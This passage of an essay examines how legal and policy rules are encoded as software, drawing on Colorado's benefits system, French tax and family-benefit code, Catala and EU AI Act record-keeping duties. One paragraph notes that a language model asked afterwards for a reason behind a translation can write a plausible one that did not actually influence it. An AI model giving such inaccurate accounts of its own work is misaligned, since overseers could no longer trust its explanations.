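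Appeals are also limited because American courts decide how thorough a hearing must be by weighing the cost of extra steps against their benefit, often to a single person. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to find a wrong rule that costs each person it affects $2,000 a year. The expert is far too expensive for one appeal, but if the rule affects 500 people, it costs them $1 million a year. Citron wants courts to count the future benefits of correcting such a rule. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued soon after the Supreme Court's main decision on welfare hearings that fair hearings would not make decisions accurate and that agencies also needed a system of quality control.

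Colorado tried the system in a few counties for only 20 days before using it statewide, and EDS did not test whether the encoded rules matched policy. Citron recommends that independent policy experts write test cases, and that agencies run them before launch and after every policy change. She suggests keeping the cases confidential if vendors might otherwise program the system just to pass them.

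Another question is who pays for corrections. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), a paper by an antipoverty group, reports that the consulting firm Deloitte has maintained the system since 2018 for $30 million to $50 million a year. The contract requires the state to buy a minimum number of hours, even if it needs fewer. A vendor paid this way has little financial reason to get a rule right the first time.

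### French taxes and family benefits

*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) shows that people outside the tax authority could not have checked whether the French income tax program mistranslated a rule or whether any taxpayer paid the wrong amount. The paper reports no case of either.

After many requests under a law similar to the US Freedom of Information Act, the tax authority published most of its rules, 92,000 lines in M, a programming language it had designed around 1990. It withheld another 35,000 lines of C code, which run the M rules several times with different inputs, because it feared that attackers could exploit them. Without the C code, taxpayers could not reproduce the calculation of their own tax.

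Merigoux and his co-authors needed more than a year to work out how M behaves, for instance when a taxpayer leaves a box blank. They first typed test cases into the authority's online simulator. Later the authority let them read its compiler in its offices, provided they took no information away. They then wrote a new compiler and a small language to replace the C code. Their version matched the old one on all the authority's usable tests, and the authority approved it as a replacement.

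This agreement does not prove that either version follows the tax code. Both run the same M rules, so if a programmer misread an article of law, both repeat the mistake, much like a shared error in a round trip. The tests that the authority's lawyers write by hand provide some independent evidence, but the researchers could use only 476 of them for a program with 2,459 inputs.

Publishing code also doesn't make it traceable to the law. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, gives an example from the published tax rules of an expression that only its writer could link to the article of law it represents.

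A related project did find a mistranslation. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) present a programming language for statutes. They used it to encode the rules for French family benefits, which fill 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. Their results matched those of an official online simulator. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they also read its source code and found that it applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, although article L755-12 exempts them.

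Like the missing court order, this was a lost exception, and the test cases had not revealed it. OpenFisca, the open-source project behind the simulator, corrected the rule after the researchers reported the error. The paper does not identify any family that lost money. The simulator only estimates benefits, but a family that saw too low an estimate might not have applied for them.

Merigoux and colleagues also describe how such errors can arise. In French agencies, lawyers turn the statute into a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers then turn the specification into code, often without looking at the statute. Interviews at one agency showed that the specification was often ambiguous and that programmers spent hours on the phone asking lawyers what it meant. If nobody writes down what was agreed on the phone, a later auditor cannot find out who chose a reading.

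### Formal rules that mirror the text

Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen argued in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (1992) that formal rules should keep the structure of their source, so that each part of the text corresponds to an identifiable part of the formal version. They called this correspondence isomorphism.

The defeasible version of the example rule comes close to it. The prohibition corresponds to r1, "unless the customer has consented" to r2, "or a court has ordered it" to r3, and the duty to notify to r4. If a translator omits r3, a reviewer who checks the policy phrase by phrase will find that "or a court has ordered it" has no counterpart.

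Catala applies the same idea to statutes. Section 121 of the US tax code excludes up to $250,000 of profit on the sale of a home from income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples. In Catala, the programmer writes the general rule next to the text of the first paragraph and the exception next to the text of the later one, where programmers would normally merge the two into one "if … then … else" statement. If Congress changes the amount for couples, the programmer can see which lines to edit. When a test case runs, the program also logs which provision it used at each step.

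The correspondence makes errors easier to look for, but people can still miss them. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students the Catala version of part of section 121, after deliberately changing a ≤ to a ≥. After a short introduction and a discussion, 7 students answered that they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said. Only 2 of those 7 had spotted the error. The researchers find this encouraging, since the students had no programming experience and did not know American tax law. It is more worrying for a company that relies on an approver's signature, because the approver may also miss errors.

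Some rules also have no corresponding clause in the regulation, such as the exception German courts made for drivers who cross a solid line to pass an obstacle. Anyone who encodes this exception has to link it to a judgment instead.

### Links, notes and versions

Where rules do not mirror the text, explicit links can do part of the same job, as in the fidelity report that AWS generates. A policy-to-tests framework published in late 2025 builds such links into every rule. It divides a policy document into passages with stable identifiers and selects those that seem to contain obligations or prohibitions. A language model then converts them into records with fixed fields, and later steps repair faulty records and merge duplicates. For the first sentence of the example, the record might contain:

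- **Source:** customer data policy, sentence 1
- **Scope:** the agent, customers' records
- **Requirement:** do not disclose the record
- **Exceptions:** the customer's consent, a court order
- **Evidence:** the log of disclosures

The full format also records how serious a breach would be and whether a program can test the rule. If the model had missed the court order, a reviewer would see one exception in the record next to a sentence that names two, but the link would not flag the omission by itself.

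The framework's developers turned a few rules from HIPAA, the American health privacy law, into checks on an agent. With the checks, the agent broke those rules far less often. This shows that the rules affected the agent's conduct, but not that they matched the law. The developers acknowledge that a model can invent plausible rules and that the format cannot represent every time limit or complex cross-reference. Merging duplicate rules is also risky. If two clauses produce one rule and the company later amends only one clause, the rule needs to be split again, and engineers will notice this only if the rule kept its links to both clauses.

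A link shows where a rule came from, but the encoder needs a separate note to record why they read the clause as they did. The French tax authority (DGFiP) keeps a list of open questions for a project that rewrites the income tax in Catala, with labels such as "interpretation required", "not validated" and "legal research in progress". For the example rule, a useful note would be: "The duty to notify covers all disclosures, including those with consent. The head of privacy decided this on 3 March because the sentence has no qualification."

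Such notes cover only the choices that somebody noticed. *Rules, Computation and Politics* studies French housing benefits. Without access to the official source code, the researchers reconstructed the calculation and met the officials who write the law. They found three kinds of small choices that developers had made without anyone noticing, which they call imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. A language model also makes such choices. If someone asks it for a reason afterwards, it can write a plausible one that may not have influenced the translation.

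Even a faithful formula becomes wrong when the text of the rule changes. *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on a testing tool for Catala programs, notes that programmers may not know which part of conventional code a new law affects. In Colorado, programmers were late in adding changes to cost-of-living adjustments. When an update is late, a system keeps making wrong decisions until programmers add it.

Suppose the company shortens the notice deadline from 24 hours to 12 on 1 March, but engineers update the formula only on 10 March. On 5 March the agent discloses a record and notifies the customer 20 hours later. This satisfies the formula but breaks the rule. An auditor can establish this only if the company kept both versions of the text and of the formula, with the dates on which each took effect. It also needs to keep old versions of the schema and of the code that sets each predicate, because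 the meaning of "consent" can change while the formula stays the same.

### Whether text or code should prevail

In practice, the code's result often stands until somebody objects. Merigoux and colleagues note that the French tax authority's results are legally binding, while those of an independent Python version of the tax and benefit rules are not. A taxpayer who disputes the official result has to show that it departs from the law.

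Some advocates of rules as code want governments to take responsibility for the formal version. In the OECD report *Cracking the code* (2020), James Mohun and Alex Roberts propose that governments publish an official machine-readable version of suitable rules alongside the text. Otherwise, each company translates the same statute separately and makes its own mistakes. An official version would also give people a specific translation to criticise. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that expressing French tax law in a better programming language offers new ways to understand and debate the law.

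Critics reply that a translation is an interpretation and can be wrong, a point that *CUTECat* makes even about code that lawyers and programmers write together. Legislators delegate power to agencies, which normally have to invite public comment before they make binding rules. Citron argues that a programmer who changes a rule while encoding it makes new policy without that authority and without public comment. She therefore suggests that agencies consider not automating policies that have gone through neither formal rulemaking nor the more usual informal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments. Official code would also reduce courts' flexibility in applying a text to unforeseen cases.

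Legislators could address the objection about authority by debating and adopting an official formal version together with the natural-language text. But few of them could read the formal version, so most would be voting on the basis of a translation back into natural language.

The Colorado example is a strong argument for letting the text prevail over the code. If the code had prevailed, its income limits for cancer patients would have been valid, though the law contained none. A state cannot change federal law through a programming error, and a company likewise cannot escape a court order because its formula has no exception for court orders.

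The published code can still matter when someone has relied on it. Suppose a company gives customers a tool that runs the formal rules, and the tool lists a customer's cancellation as free when the written policy includes a fee. The written policy should apply from then on, but it seems fair for the company to bear the cost of that one cancellation, because it was in a better position than the customer to find the error.

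### Records that the law requires

The US constitutional right to due process requires agencies to notify people of decisions that affect their benefits or liberty. Citron explains that a sufficient notice covers the issues, the evidence and how the agency decides. Colorado's system sent notices that read "Eligibility Denied" without giving a reason. An agency can hardly write a better notice if its software does not record which rule it applied.

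The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include those that decide on public benefits. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. It must include the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, dated and signed test reports, and changes to the system.

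These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by their use, such as those for public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The reasons and assumptions in the documentation could well include how a provider chose to read an ambiguous clause. But the Act does not expressly require a link from each formal rule to its source, or a record of who approved the translation. It may not cover systems like Colorado's at all, because one of its recitals excludes software that only carries out rules defined solely by people, and programmers wrote Colorado's tables by hand. A rule set drafted by a language model but applied by ordinary software is harder to classify.

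The agent in the example would probably not count as high-risk either, since the Act does not list answering requests for customer records as a high-risk use. But if the company relies on consent, the EU's data protection regulation already requires it to be able to show that the customer consented. The company would need to keep the customer's actual statement, or a record of the button she pressed and the text next to it, because a log containing only "consent = true" would not be enough.

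Six months is also a short time for finding a wrong rule. Almost two years passed between the first newspaper report on Colorado's cancer patients and the correction. An agency that deleted its logs after the minimum period could still correct such a rule but could no longer use the logs to identify most of the patients it had turned away.
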